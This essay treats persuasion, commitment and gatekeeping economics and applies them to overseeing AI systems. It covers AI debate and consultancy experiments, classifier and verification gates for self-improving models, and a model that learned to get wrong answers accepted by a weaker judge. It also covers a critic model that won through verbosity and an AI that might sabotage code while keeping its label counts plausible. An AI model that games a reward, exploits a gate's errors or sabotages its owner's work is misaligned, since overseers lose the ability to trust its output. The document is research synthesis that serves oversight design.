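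Suppose a well-known applicant is worth either 10 or 3 and an obscure one either 7 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. The committee and the director agree on these values, but an empty post is worth 6 to the director and nothing to the committee. If the committee honestly named the better applicant each time, the obscure applicants it named would be worth 5.5 on average, and the director would refuse them because an empty post is worth more to her. In equilibrium, when the two applicants are worth 3 and 4, the committee names the well-known one half the time, even though both sides prefer the obscure one. This raises the average value of the obscure applicants it names to 6, and the director accepts three-quarters of them. Her average result is 7.63, compared with 7.75 if she could commit to accepting every recommendation.

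### How much commitment the proposer needs

Commitment determines whether the prosecutor gets 60% or nothing, so the sceptic and the information designer disagree mainly about how much commitment real proposers have. In the model of Lipnowski and colleagues, an institution issues the report as planned with probability *x*. Otherwise the sender learns the truth and dictates the message. The audience cannot tell which has happened.

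A prosecutor who can interfere will flag everybody. The judge convicts on a flag as long as no more than 30 of the 70 innocent defendants receive one. If the investigation is perfectly accurate when nobody interferes, the number of innocent people flagged is 70 × (1 − *x*), which is at most 30 when *x* is at least 4/7, or 57%. At or above that level, the prosecutor can still get the full 60% convicted by ordering a more accurate investigation to make up for the interference. Below it, the judge ignores the flags and convicts nobody. Raising the share of investigations the prosecutor can corrupt from two in five to half therefore cuts the conviction rate from 60% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust and prove that one occurs for some prior and some level of credibility whenever the two sides' interests conflict.

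Distrust can also benefit the audience. In the paper's main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 75% sure that it is bad, and a small one otherwise. If the bank is fully independent, the leader orders a report that is right 75% of the time, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report. If the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, that report would no longer persuade the firm to make a large investment, so the leader does best to order a report that reveals everything, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

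The judge gets no such benefit and is right 70% of the time at every value of *x*. The firm gains because the original report's bad news was vague, and the leader has to make it more precise to keep the good news believable. The prosecutor's bad news already proves innocence, so it cannot be made more precise.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a different weakness. The sender carries out and reports one public test honestly, but may run more in secret and publish only the results it likes. Drug companies can do this with trials they run after approval. The legal duty to report is weak, since only 41% of the 4,209 trials due to report to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019 did so within the one-year limit. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra tests, the sender can run that many uninformative ones and publish them all, which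 proves that it has hidden nothing. If the audience is unsure of the maximum, a sender that can run more tests is harder to believe, and in many settings it cannot get the full benefit of commitment.

The prosecutor can still get a 60% conviction rate, because secret tests would add nothing when a flagged defendant already faces conviction and a cleared one is certainly innocent. But Dai and colleagues also prove that a second outcome is possible if the judge can't put an upper limit on the number of secret tests. In that outcome, the judge assumes the worst that is consistent with the evidence, the prosecutor responds by revealing everything, and the conviction rate is 30%. Both outcomes are consistent with perfect reasoning on both sides. Which one occurs depends on how suspicious the prosecutor expects the judge to be.

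### A laboratory test of commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these predictions on 384 students at New York University. An urn held one red ball and two blue ones, and a computer drew one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender was thus in the prosecutor's position, with a prior of one-third that the ball was red.

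The sender first announced how often she would send each message for each colour. She then saw the ball and could secretly revise her plan. The receiver's message came from the announced plan with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. In half the groups senders could lie, and in the other half they could only tell the truth or send a blank message. Each student played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis covers the last ten. The scores below are correlations between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would have made. A score of 0 means the sender conveyed nothing useful, and 1 means she revealed everything.

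| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying possible, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lying possible, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Lying impossible, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Lying impossible, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could not. Senders also broke their promises when they had the chance. With lying possible and 80% commitment, the announced plans scored 0.43 and the secret revisions only 0.02.

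The effect sizes fit the theory less well. Under full commitment a ban on lying should make no difference, but the scores were 0.77 with the ban and 0.34 without it. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, in which some senders behaved as if they had no commitment. These senders revealed everything when lying was banned and nothing useful when it was allowed. About 30% of the strategies fitted this description in each of the two groups with 80% commitment. The experiment cannot show why senders behaved this way. The ban protected receivers better than the theory predicts, but a more capable proposer would probably make this mistake less often.

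The receivers were not perfectly rational either. In a simpler version of the game with 70 students, described in the 2019 paper by Fréchette and colleagues, receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the evidence made red at least 50% likely, and 11% of the time when it did not. Evidence that only just favoured red often failed to persuade them, so the most profitable strategy was slightly more honest than the theoretical one, though it still involved hiding some of the truth.

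### An AI whose reports people can observe

Suppose an AI labels proposed code changes "ready" or "not ready". 30% of the changes are sound, and the owner installs a change if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. She cannot see how the AI chooses its labels, but she can count how often it uses each one over thousands of cases.

Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, analyse a sender who can secretly alter its messages as long as their overall proportions stay the same. They prove that the sender gains nothing from these alterations if its payoff does not depend on the truth. An AI that only wants as many changes installed as possible could therefore label changes the way the prosecutor flags defendants, and the owner would have reason to believe the labels. The owner would only need to count the labels for this strategy to work, and 60% of the changes would be installed.

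The result is different if the AI would rather have the flawed changes go in than the sound ones. Lin and Liu's example is a used-car dealer who profits from every sale but would rather keep the good cars. Suppose 30 of every 100 cars are good, and the dealer promises to pass 60, including all the good ones. She could instead fail every good car and pass 60 of the 70 bad ones, and the total would be the same, so a buyer who understands this buys nothing. Similarly, an owner who knows her AI wants to sabotage her code should ignore its labels. If she doesn't know what the AI wants, she can't tell from the proportion of "ready" labels which of the two cases she is in.

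The owner can learn more by checking a sample of the labels against the truth or by running the AI on changes whose quality she already knows. A deployed model also keeps the same weights until somebody updates it, which may commit it more firmly than a promise commits a prosecutor. An AI with a long record is closer to the committed prosecutor than to one who merely talks, provided it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. The record helps the AI more than the owner, because it makes the labels credible enough to act on but leaves her right only 70% of the time. But it also shows her that half of the "ready" labels are wrong, so she has grounds to demand better ones.

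The owner does best if she can check the evidence behind each label. If her own systems record every test the AI runs, and she knows that a conclusive test exists for each change, she can treat a missing result as a failure. She then approves only the 30% of changes that are sound.

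## The case that the gatekeeper can regain control by choosing its rules

An owner who logs every test and treats a missing result as a failure has fixed her rule before the AI submits anything. Moving first can change the outcome a great deal. On the line, a gatekeeper that waits for the proposal and then does what is best for itself gets 0.6. If it commits beforehand, as a program can, to accepting only 0.3, the proposer submits 0.3 because it prefers that to the default of 0.

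Usually, though, the owner does not know which policies are available, or cannot write a rule that describes her ideal. She can still limit what she will accept, hide her criteria, make submissions costly or bring in rival proposers.

### Permitting only some proposals

Mark Armstrong and John Vickers published the standard model of permitted projects in 2010, and Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) summarise it in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*. The proposer can see several projects. The gatekeeper knows only how likely each kind of project is, but can check the one the proposer submits. She announces in advance which kinds she will permit. Armstrong and Vickers worked out the best set of permitted projects in particular cases. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, instead asked how much the gatekeeper loses by not searching for herself.

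Suppose the search committee interviews three applicants. Each applicant's value to the director is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and an empty post is worth 0. She sees only the applicant the committee names, but she can tell what that person is worth. The table shows the average value she gets.

| Director's rule | Committee's taste is unrelated to hers | Committee prefers whoever she likes least |
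|---|---|---|
| Accept anyone | 50 | 25 |
| Accept only 50 or more | 66 | 61 |
| Interview and choose for herself | 75 | 75 |

A simple threshold recovers most of the gatekeeper's loss, even with a hostile committee. It works only if the gatekeeper keeps to it even when all three applicants fall below the threshold of 50, which happens one time in eight and leaves the post empty.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, as long as the proposer never prefers a rejection, the gatekeeper can always choose a threshold that secures at least half the value it would get by searching directly, however the two sides' preferences are related. They borrow the argument from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees a series of prizes one at a time and must take or leave each before seeing the next, while a prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the best. According to a result called a *prophet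 inequality*, a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half of what the prophet gets.

If the applicants are lined up with the committee's favourite first, the committee names the first person in the line who meets the director's threshold, just as the gambler takes the first prize that is good enough. The director is in the gambler's position, and the prophet corresponds to a director who could interview everyone.

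The proof is short. Let *M* be the value of the best applicant, and set the threshold *θ* so that *M* exceeds it exactly half the time. (Values that come in lumps need a little more care.) The director then fills the post half the time, which gives her at least *θ*/2 on average. She also gets whatever the named applicant is worth above *θ*. Consider any one applicant. At least half the time, none of the others passes, and the committee then has to name this applicant if he or she passes. So the director collects at least half of each applicant's expected excess over *θ*. Added together, those excesses are at least as large as the best applicant's excess alone. Her total is therefore at least

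*θ*/2 + ½ E[max(*M* − *θ*, 0)] ≥ ½ E[*M*].

In the example, this threshold is about 79, and the director gets 44 on average when the committee is hostile. That is above half of 75 but well below the 61 she gets with a threshold of 50, so the guarantee is cautious. If the two sides' tastes are independent, the guarantee rises to 63%. It approaches 74.5% in long searches if she can also see how much the committee likes each applicant and sets a higher threshold for the ones it likes best.

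Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that a gatekeeper who can commit to her rules loses nothing by being limited to yes or no. She can publish a list of acceptable solutions and let the proposer submit one, which achieves anything she could achieve through a more elaborate exchange of messages.

The assumptions about the search matter more. The proposer draws a known number of candidates independently from a distribution the gatekeeper knows. Suppose the committee becomes more capable and interviews 30 people instead of three. If the director leaves her threshold at 50, a hostile committee can find her somebody worth about 53, when the best applicant is worth about 97. If she knows about the longer search and raises the threshold to 90, she gets 89. But if she asks for 90 and the committee has interviewed only three people, the post stays empty 73% of the time. Extra capability therefore helps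 a gatekeeper who can update her rule to match. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that she needs to know how hard the proposer searched more than how much it stands to gain.

The gatekeeper also has to be able to check what she is getting. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe later work in which she cannot see a submission's value and can only rule whole options in or out, and other work in which she has to pay for each inspection. No rule can guarantee her a fixed share of what she would get by searching herself in either case. A gate with a large specification gap is in much the same position.

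### Keeping the criteria private

The proposer who asks for 0.6 needs to know that the gatekeeper's ideal is 0.3. Kartik and colleagues study a proposer who does not know the ideal and may offer several options at once. For example, a search committee can put forward a shortlist, and a bill can let the executive spend any amount up to a limit.

Suppose the default is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the gatekeeper's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere in between. The proposer's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 1.

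| What the proposer knows and offers | Gatekeeper's average distance from its ideal | Proposer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the ideal, makes one offer | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Does not know it, makes one offer (2/3) | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Does not know it, offers everything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

With a single offer, the proposer has to guess what the gatekeeper will accept, and a third of the time it asks for too much and gets nothing. It does better by letting the gatekeeper pick any policy between the default and the proposer's ideal. A gatekeeper whose ideal is 0.3 then chooses 0.3. Kartik and colleagues prove that in cases like this one, no other arrangement would be better for the proposer, including several rounds of bargaining or offers that involve a lottery.

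Suppose the proposer deleted the options between 0.2 and 0.4. A gatekeeper with an ideal of 0.35 would move up to 0.4, which the proposer likes, but one with an ideal of 0.25 would move down to 0.2. If lower ideals are at least as likely as higher ones, the proposer gains nothing on average and takes on more risk, which is why it concedes so much.

The gatekeeper gains less from keeping its ideal secret when the proposer expects to get its way. If the proposer thinks the gatekeeper is more likely to have a higher ideal than a lower one, and minds each extra unit of distance equally, it offers only its own ideal. The gatekeeper then ends up exactly as far from its ideal as if the proposer had known it. More generally, Kartik and colleagues find that when the shortlist runs from some minimum up to the proposer's ideal, the proposer raises the minimum as it becomes more confident that the gatekeeper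 agrees with it. The gatekeeper therefore has some reason to seem hard to please.

The shortlist also requires a gatekeeper that can choose among options. A gatekeeper that can only accept or reject a single submission gets the outcome in the middle row of the table, which is still better than the first row's.

Publishing the verifier gives up these advantages, because a proposer that can read the code or run its own copy knows the acceptance set exactly and is back in the first row. Even if the owner hides the code, a proposer may be able to work out the criteria from what the verifier rejects. Owners still have good reasons to publish, since outsiders can then look for errors and honest proposers can find out what to submit. The threshold rule in the last example also has to be public, because the committee must know it to search for someone who passes. Secrecy therefore seems most useful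 to a gatekeeper who cannot commit to a rule, while one who can commit and knows which rule she wants does better by announcing it.

### Making submissions costly

A gatekeeper can also discourage bad submissions. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a company knows whether its drug works and the regulator does not. A trial costs $10 million. The regulator's test approves 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't.

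A company with a worthless drug has a 5% chance of passing a $10 million trial. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, the company expects to earn $5 million, which doesn't cover the trial. It doesn't apply, so every approved drug works. If the test stays the same but approval brings $1 billion, the company expects $50 million, so it applies. With 20 worthless drugs for every one that works, an average of one worthless drug is then approved for every 0.8 that work, and 56% of approved drugs are useless.

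In general, a company submits a worthless product whenever

false-approval rate × profit > cost of the trial.

To deter applications for worthless drugs, the regulator has to keep the false-approval rate below the cost divided by the profit. In the second case that limit is 1%, so a rate of 0.5% would be enough.

Bates and colleagues apply this to simplified versions of the US drug regulator's procedures, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. Two successful trials are normally enough for approval, and a worthless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts. Those odds would deter a company from testing a worthless drug if approval would earn it $10 billion, but not if approval would earn it $100 billion. A looser procedure that requires only one success in two trials would approve 4.9% of worthless drugs, and the company that stands to earn $10 billion would then make $444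 million on average by testing one. The regulator rarely accepts so little evidence, but Bates and colleagues cite the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab as an exception.

The regulator can also tie the reward to the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues use *e-values*, scores that are never negative and average at most 1 if the product is worthless. If the company's permitted profit is the trial's cost multiplied by an e-value, a worthless product cannot make money on average. They prove that only contracts of this type give the regulator the best possible protection when she has no idea what share of products are worthless.

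*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to evidence that accumulates over time, where a company might stop as soon as the results look good. If the product is worthless, the chance that a suitable running score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the company continues. A regulator who charges $10 million could therefore promise a licence worth $100 million when the score reaches 20, and a further $500 million when it reaches 100. If the product is worthless, each promise is worth at most $5 million to the company on average, so the two together are worth no more than the fee and the company cannot expect to profit.

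The costs also deter companies with good products. In the first example, a company whose drug works will not run a $10 million trial unless approval is worth at least $12.5 million, so treatments for rare diseases may never reach the regulator. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, include this loss in the regulator's calculation and let companies choose how large a trial to run. Under a stricter test, a product has to be more effective before its maker will apply. Using data on three categories of drugs, they find that the conventional 5% threshold suits drugs with typical revenues fairly well.

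Charging for evidence can even leave the gatekeeper less informed. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) studies a proposer that already knows something about its product and pays for a public test. If good news costs much more to produce than bad news, as when a start-up pays its engineers a bonus for every feature that works, an informative test is especially expensive for a confident proposer. Confident and doubtful proposers may then choose the same weak test, and the gatekeeper can learn less than if the proposer had known nothing beforehand.

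An AI's submissions may cost almost nothing. Suppose each costs a cent of computing and an approval is worth $1,000 to the AI or its operator. To deter worthless submissions, the gatekeeper would have to keep its false-approval rate below 1 in 100,000. As the cost approaches zero, so does the highest safe error rate, until only a sound gate, which never approves a worthless submission, would deter them. The gatekeeper could restore a cost by requiring a deposit that the proposer forfeits on rejection. With a false-approval rate of 5%, a $53 deposit would make a worthless submission unprofitable on average, while a good submission with an 80% chance of approval would still be worth about $789.

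The deposit has to be something the proposer values. A fine would do little to deter an AI that does not care about money, and a proposer that badly wants one particular outcome may be willing to lose many deposits. Limiting the number of future submissions may work better, since being able to submit is useful for almost any goal an AI might have. Chugg and colleagues mention related work in which the gatekeeper influences proposers through their future access to testing.

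The cost of research also affects who should control it before approval. In 2019, Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani compared several arrangements in a model where a company pays for evidence step by step while a regulator waits to be convinced. They found that giving the company authority over approval is best for society when research is expensive enough. An AI's research is often cheap, so this reasoning favours leaving control with the gatekeeper.

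### Bringing in rivals

Romer and Rosenthal's school board was powerful because it had no competitor. Suppose a second proposer, whose ideal is 0, can also submit a policy, and the gatekeeper takes whichever is closer to its own ideal of 0.3. If the first proposer submits 0.6, the second can win with 0.05. The first then has to submit less than 0.55, and so on until both submit 0.3. The gatekeeper gets its ideal without committing to or hiding anything.

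Now suppose the second proposer's ideal is 0.8. Both proposers want more than the gatekeeper does, so neither has a reason to propose less than the other, and the outcome can stay at 0.6. Rivals with the same bias help the gatekeeper only if each cares about having its own proposal chosen. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe work on such proposers, who get nothing unless the gatekeeper selects their own project. In some versions of that model, once there are enough proposers, the gatekeeper does nearly as well as by searching for herself.

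Rivalry can also improve the evidence. The prosecutor's best investigation left the judge exactly 50% sure that a flagged defendant was guilty. A defence lawyer who could also order investigations would look further into the flagged cases, since almost any added doubt would produce an acquittal. The prosecutor would then respond with more evidence. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one of them can gain by telling her more, so the only stable result is that she learns everything. She then convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and acquits the rest. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed more generally in 2017 that competing senders never leave the gatekeeper with less information than colluding ones would, provided that each can add any available evidence to what the others supply.

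Even cheap talk can become informative when the gatekeeper consults two advisers with different biases. In 2002 Marco Battaglini analysed decisions with several dimensions, where both advisers know the truth. Suppose one adviser always wants more spent on roads but agrees with the minister about schools, while the other always wants more spent on schools but agrees about roads. The minister can ask the first about schools and the second about roads, and neither gains by lying. This fails if the decision has only one dimension or if the advisers share a bias.

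*Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a general condition for AI advisers. Write *u* for the user's payoff from taking action *a* when the truth is *y*, and *U*₁, …, *U*ₖ for the payoffs of *k* AIs. The user is protected if there are weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* ≈ *u*(*a*, *y*)

for every action and every truth. Mathematicians would say that the user's payoff lies in, or close to, the *convex hull* of the AIs' payoffs. The proposers on the line show what this means. If losses are squared distances, mixing 30% of the loss of a proposer at 1 with 70% of the loss of one at 0 gives the loss of a gatekeeper at 0.3, plus a constant. No mixture of proposers at 1 and 0.8 does.

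In the paper's own example, a doctor consults several medical AIs. Each wants the patient to recover but also favours its sponsor's drugs. A prescription that pleases one sponsor disappoints the others, so the biases cancel out when averaged. The paper proves that if a single perfectly aligned AI could lead the doctor to the best treatment, competition among the biased ones will too, in every equilibrium. In another version, the doctor tests all the AIs and then uses only the best. She again does about as well as with an aligned AI, this time without any assumption about who knows what. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the prosecutor and the defence lawyer still reveal everything even though they fail it because neither cares about the truth.

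Biases that all the AIs share do not cancel out. Even when the best treatment is no drug, every sponsor would rather the doctor prescribed something, and the average AI would share that bias. Rival proposers may have this problem in general, because they all want the gatekeeper to accept something. The paper also assumes that each designer commits to how its AI will behave and that the AIs do not collude.

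In one of the paper's experiments, a language model with a particular prompt stood in for a human rating 1,000 ethical scenarios, and 100 rewordings of the prompt stood in for imperfect AIs. The best weighted mixture of these AIs matched the "human" ratings much more closely than the best single AI did. Rewordings are a favourable test, because their errors probably scatter around the target. The result also held for real people's answers to opinion polls, which is more persuasive. However, it shows only that a good mixture exists, not that real AIs would compete as the theory predicts.

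### One adviser or two debaters

In *AI debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. The judge in consultancy is in a position close to that of a gatekeeper with one proposer.

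The early results, from 2023 and 2024, were mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too, so some of it came from finding evidence rather than from testing arguments.

Two newer experiments used human judges and recorded their answers before and after they saw the AI's output. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged statements about unfamiliar technologies after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. In both experiments, random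 guessing would be right half the time.

| Judges' accuracy | One adviser: before → after | Two debaters: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, while a single adviser helped in neither. In Rahman and colleagues' data, only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it after a lone adviser argued for a wrong one. Debate is still far from reliable as a gate, since judges were wrong in 30% of cases in one experiment and 42% in the other. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment to 65.3%.

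AI judges gained less consistently. In the same experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues suggest an explanation, based on an experiment in which one AI solved programming and logic problems, another criticised the answers, and a weaker one decided whether they were correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Where criticism helped, it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. Five pairings are too few to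 establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, an owner could test whether it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge checks its claims.

Debate may matter more when the proposer learns from the gatekeeper's decisions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge to reject answers, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. But the critic was also a kind of proposer, and in early trials it learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the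 answer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words or fewer, which also restricted its honest objections.

A large gap in capability between the AIs and the judge still matters when the AIs are rivals. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the stronger system is 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer, and less often as the stronger system improves further. A chess player with a 400-point lead would expect to score about 91%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the true answer helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones, and suggested that this advantage could shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

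## Does an imperfect check weaken as the proposer searches harder?

The containment theorems assume a gate that never breaks its rule, but judges in the debate experiments were often wrong. The positions first differ on gates that sometimes break their rule, and on what happens when the proposer has more time or skill to search for a way through.

A gate can be imperfect in two ways. It may make mistakes about what it checks, as when an assistant examines applicants' degree certificates and misses one forgery in a hundred. It may also check the wrong thing accurately, as when a program authenticates every certificate correctly but the director wants a good teacher. Searching harder can help the proposer in both cases, but the owner needs a different remedy for each.

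### Repeated tries

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts a bad submission with probability *a* and judges each one independently. It rejects any given bad submission with probability 1 − *a*, and it rejects all of *n* bad submissions with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

| Bad submissions | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate | 0.01% error rate |
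|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 5% |

If the gatekeeper wrongly approves 1% of bad proposals, a proposer has a better than even chance of getting one approved after 69 tries. This takes persistence but no skill, so deposits and limits on submissions are most useful against this kind of search.

The formula suits a gate that errs at random, such as a rota of tired reviewers or a language model whose answers vary from run to run. Such a gate may accept a submission it rejected earlier, but a deterministic program that rejects a file once will reject it every time. The proposer can get a bad submission past such a program only if there is one that the program accepts and the proposer can find, or in the earlier notation, only if *A* ∩ *F* contains anything bad.

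If the proposer tries different submissions at random, the formula applies again, with *a* now the share of bad submissions that the program accepts. But a capable proposer may be able to work out where the program is likely to be wrong, or test candidates on its own copy of the program, so that the owner sees only the one that passes. It can also reuse any error it finds. But the owner can fix an error in the program permanently, whereas a reviewer who has been told about a mistake may still repeat it.

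*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) tested a deterministic gate of this type. A small language model read the written requirements for a machine, then proposed which sensor reading to use and which direction to count as positive. A fixed program released the plan only if it could derive both choices from the requirements. In 22 of the tasks that reached the model, the requirements did not settle the answer. The model invented a plan in 21 of those tasks, and the program rejected all 21.

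The program released 83 plans in the main test, and none was wrong. A program that erred in 3.5% of its releases would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 83, so the test doesn't rule out an error rate of up to about 3.5%. In later tests on new tasks, one of 146 releases was wrong. The model was not searching for the program's errors, and a proposer that did might find more.

### Classifier gates and sound gates

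An owner who expects many submissions can limit the total risk by lowering the error rate, but a stricter gate usually rejects more good submissions too. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how severe this trade-off is. In the paper's setting, an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a gate accepts or rejects each change. The owner wants the false-acceptance rates to add up to a finite total over an unlimited number of steps, and the gate to keep accepting safe changes for ever.

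Scrivens compares two kinds of gate. A *classifier* measures some features of a change and estimates whether it is safe. Scrivens assumes that any group of feature values that includes safe changes also includes unsafe ones, so a classifier must reject every change to avoid accepting any unsafe ones. A sound *verification gate* accepts only changes it can prove safe. In Scrivens's example, the owner starts from parameters that are safe by some margin and has a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change as the parameters change. The gate accepts any change too small to use up the margin.

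Suppose the feature is a single number with a normal distribution, and the averages for safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. At a false-acceptance rate of *δ*, the best possible classifier accepts a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*δ*) + 1)

of the safe changes, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the owner lets the false-acceptance rates add up to 1 over a million steps, *δ* is one in a million, and the classifier accepts about 87 of every million safe changes. A verifier that can prove half of the safe changes safe accepts 500,000. Over only 100 steps with the same total risk, the classifier accepts about nine in 100, which may be enough for some owners.

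Scrivens also proves that the expected number of safe changes a classifier accepts stays finite, however long the system runs, if the false-acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* greater than 1. The proof does not cover some error rates that fall more slowly. It also assumes continuous parameters, and it fails if the features completely separate safe changes from unsafe ones.

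The contrast between classifying and proving is not so sharp, because "accept any small change" is also a simple yes-or-no rule. That rule falls outside the theorem because it checks the parameters directly, and there is a region of them with no unsafe changes. The classifiers receive only a summary in which safe and unsafe changes are mixed. The result is therefore mainly about how much information is available to the gate.

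The comparison draws proposals from a fixed distribution, so it understates the damage a proposer could do by searching for the classifier's errors. A sound gate has no such errors. But the comparison also counts all safe changes as equally useful, and a gate that accepts only small ones may miss the best. When Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the gate accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. However, the limit on how quickly behaviour could change was an estimate, and "safe" meant only that the model had not become much worse at predicting text.

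### An exact check of the wrong thing

That definition of safety leaves a large specification gap, since a model can predict text well and still write harmful things. Proposals in the running example have so far had only a size. To show how such a gap affects the outcome, we can add a second number for how the money is divided. The gatekeeper's ideal division is 0, which is also the division under the default, and the proposer's ideal is 1. The gate is a program that still checks only the size and accepts any size from 0 to 0.6.

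The proposer submits a budget of size 0.6 with a division of 1. If both sides measure distance in a straight line, the gatekeeper's owner ends up

√(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.04

from her ideal, more than three times as far as if the program had refused. A proposer that wanted a division of 0.5 would get 0.5, and one that wanted −1 would get −1. The second dimension is wholly the proposer's choice, and the default no longer sets the owner's floor. A stricter check on size barely helps, because even a program that accepted only 0.3 would leave her a distance of 1 from her ideal.

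If the gate could check both numbers, it would accept only proposals within 0.3 of her ideal. The proposer's best submission would then have a size of about 0.47 and a division of about 0.25.

Drafting skill stops helping the proposer once the budget's size, which the gate checks, reaches 0.6. The gate doesn't limit how the money is divided, so the division depends on what the proposer can devise. A proposer that knows few ways to divide the money may get no further than 0.1 on that dimension. A program that tests only size will keep accepting budgets divided to suit the proposer, but a person who understood the proposer's motives could refuse them all, because the default is better for her than any of them.

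İşcan's gate has a gap of this type. When the requirements left a fact open, the system could ask the user and add the answer to the requirements. İşcan paired tasks with wrong user answers, and the gate released an incorrect plan in 169 of 431 pairings. The gate was still applying its rule correctly, because it checks whether a plan follows from the requirements and cannot check whether the requirements are true.

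### When a high score stops meaning much

Many gates compute a score and accept whatever scores highest or passes a threshold. The score can be written as *S* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the submission's true value and *X* is the error. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a submission scores *s*, the expected values of *V* and *X* are equal by symmetry. They add up to *s*, so each is *s*/2.

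If the spreads differ, the real share is Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula for normal errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With equal spreads, a proposer that submits the highest-scoring of 100 random drafts gets a score of about 3.5 on average, of which 1.8 is real. With 10,000 drafts, the score is about 5.4, of which 2.7 is real. The score overstates the value by a growing amount, but the owner still gains from the extra search.

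Other kinds of error can reverse this. Suppose the score is usually exactly right, but one draft in 10,000 sets off a glitch that adds 10 points regardless of the draft's quality.

| Score required | Average true value of drafts that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 |

The owner gets worse work when she raises the threshold from 2 to 6. Nearly all the drafts that pass at 2 are good, but only about one draft in a billion is truly worth 6, so almost everything that passes at 6 is a glitch of average quality.

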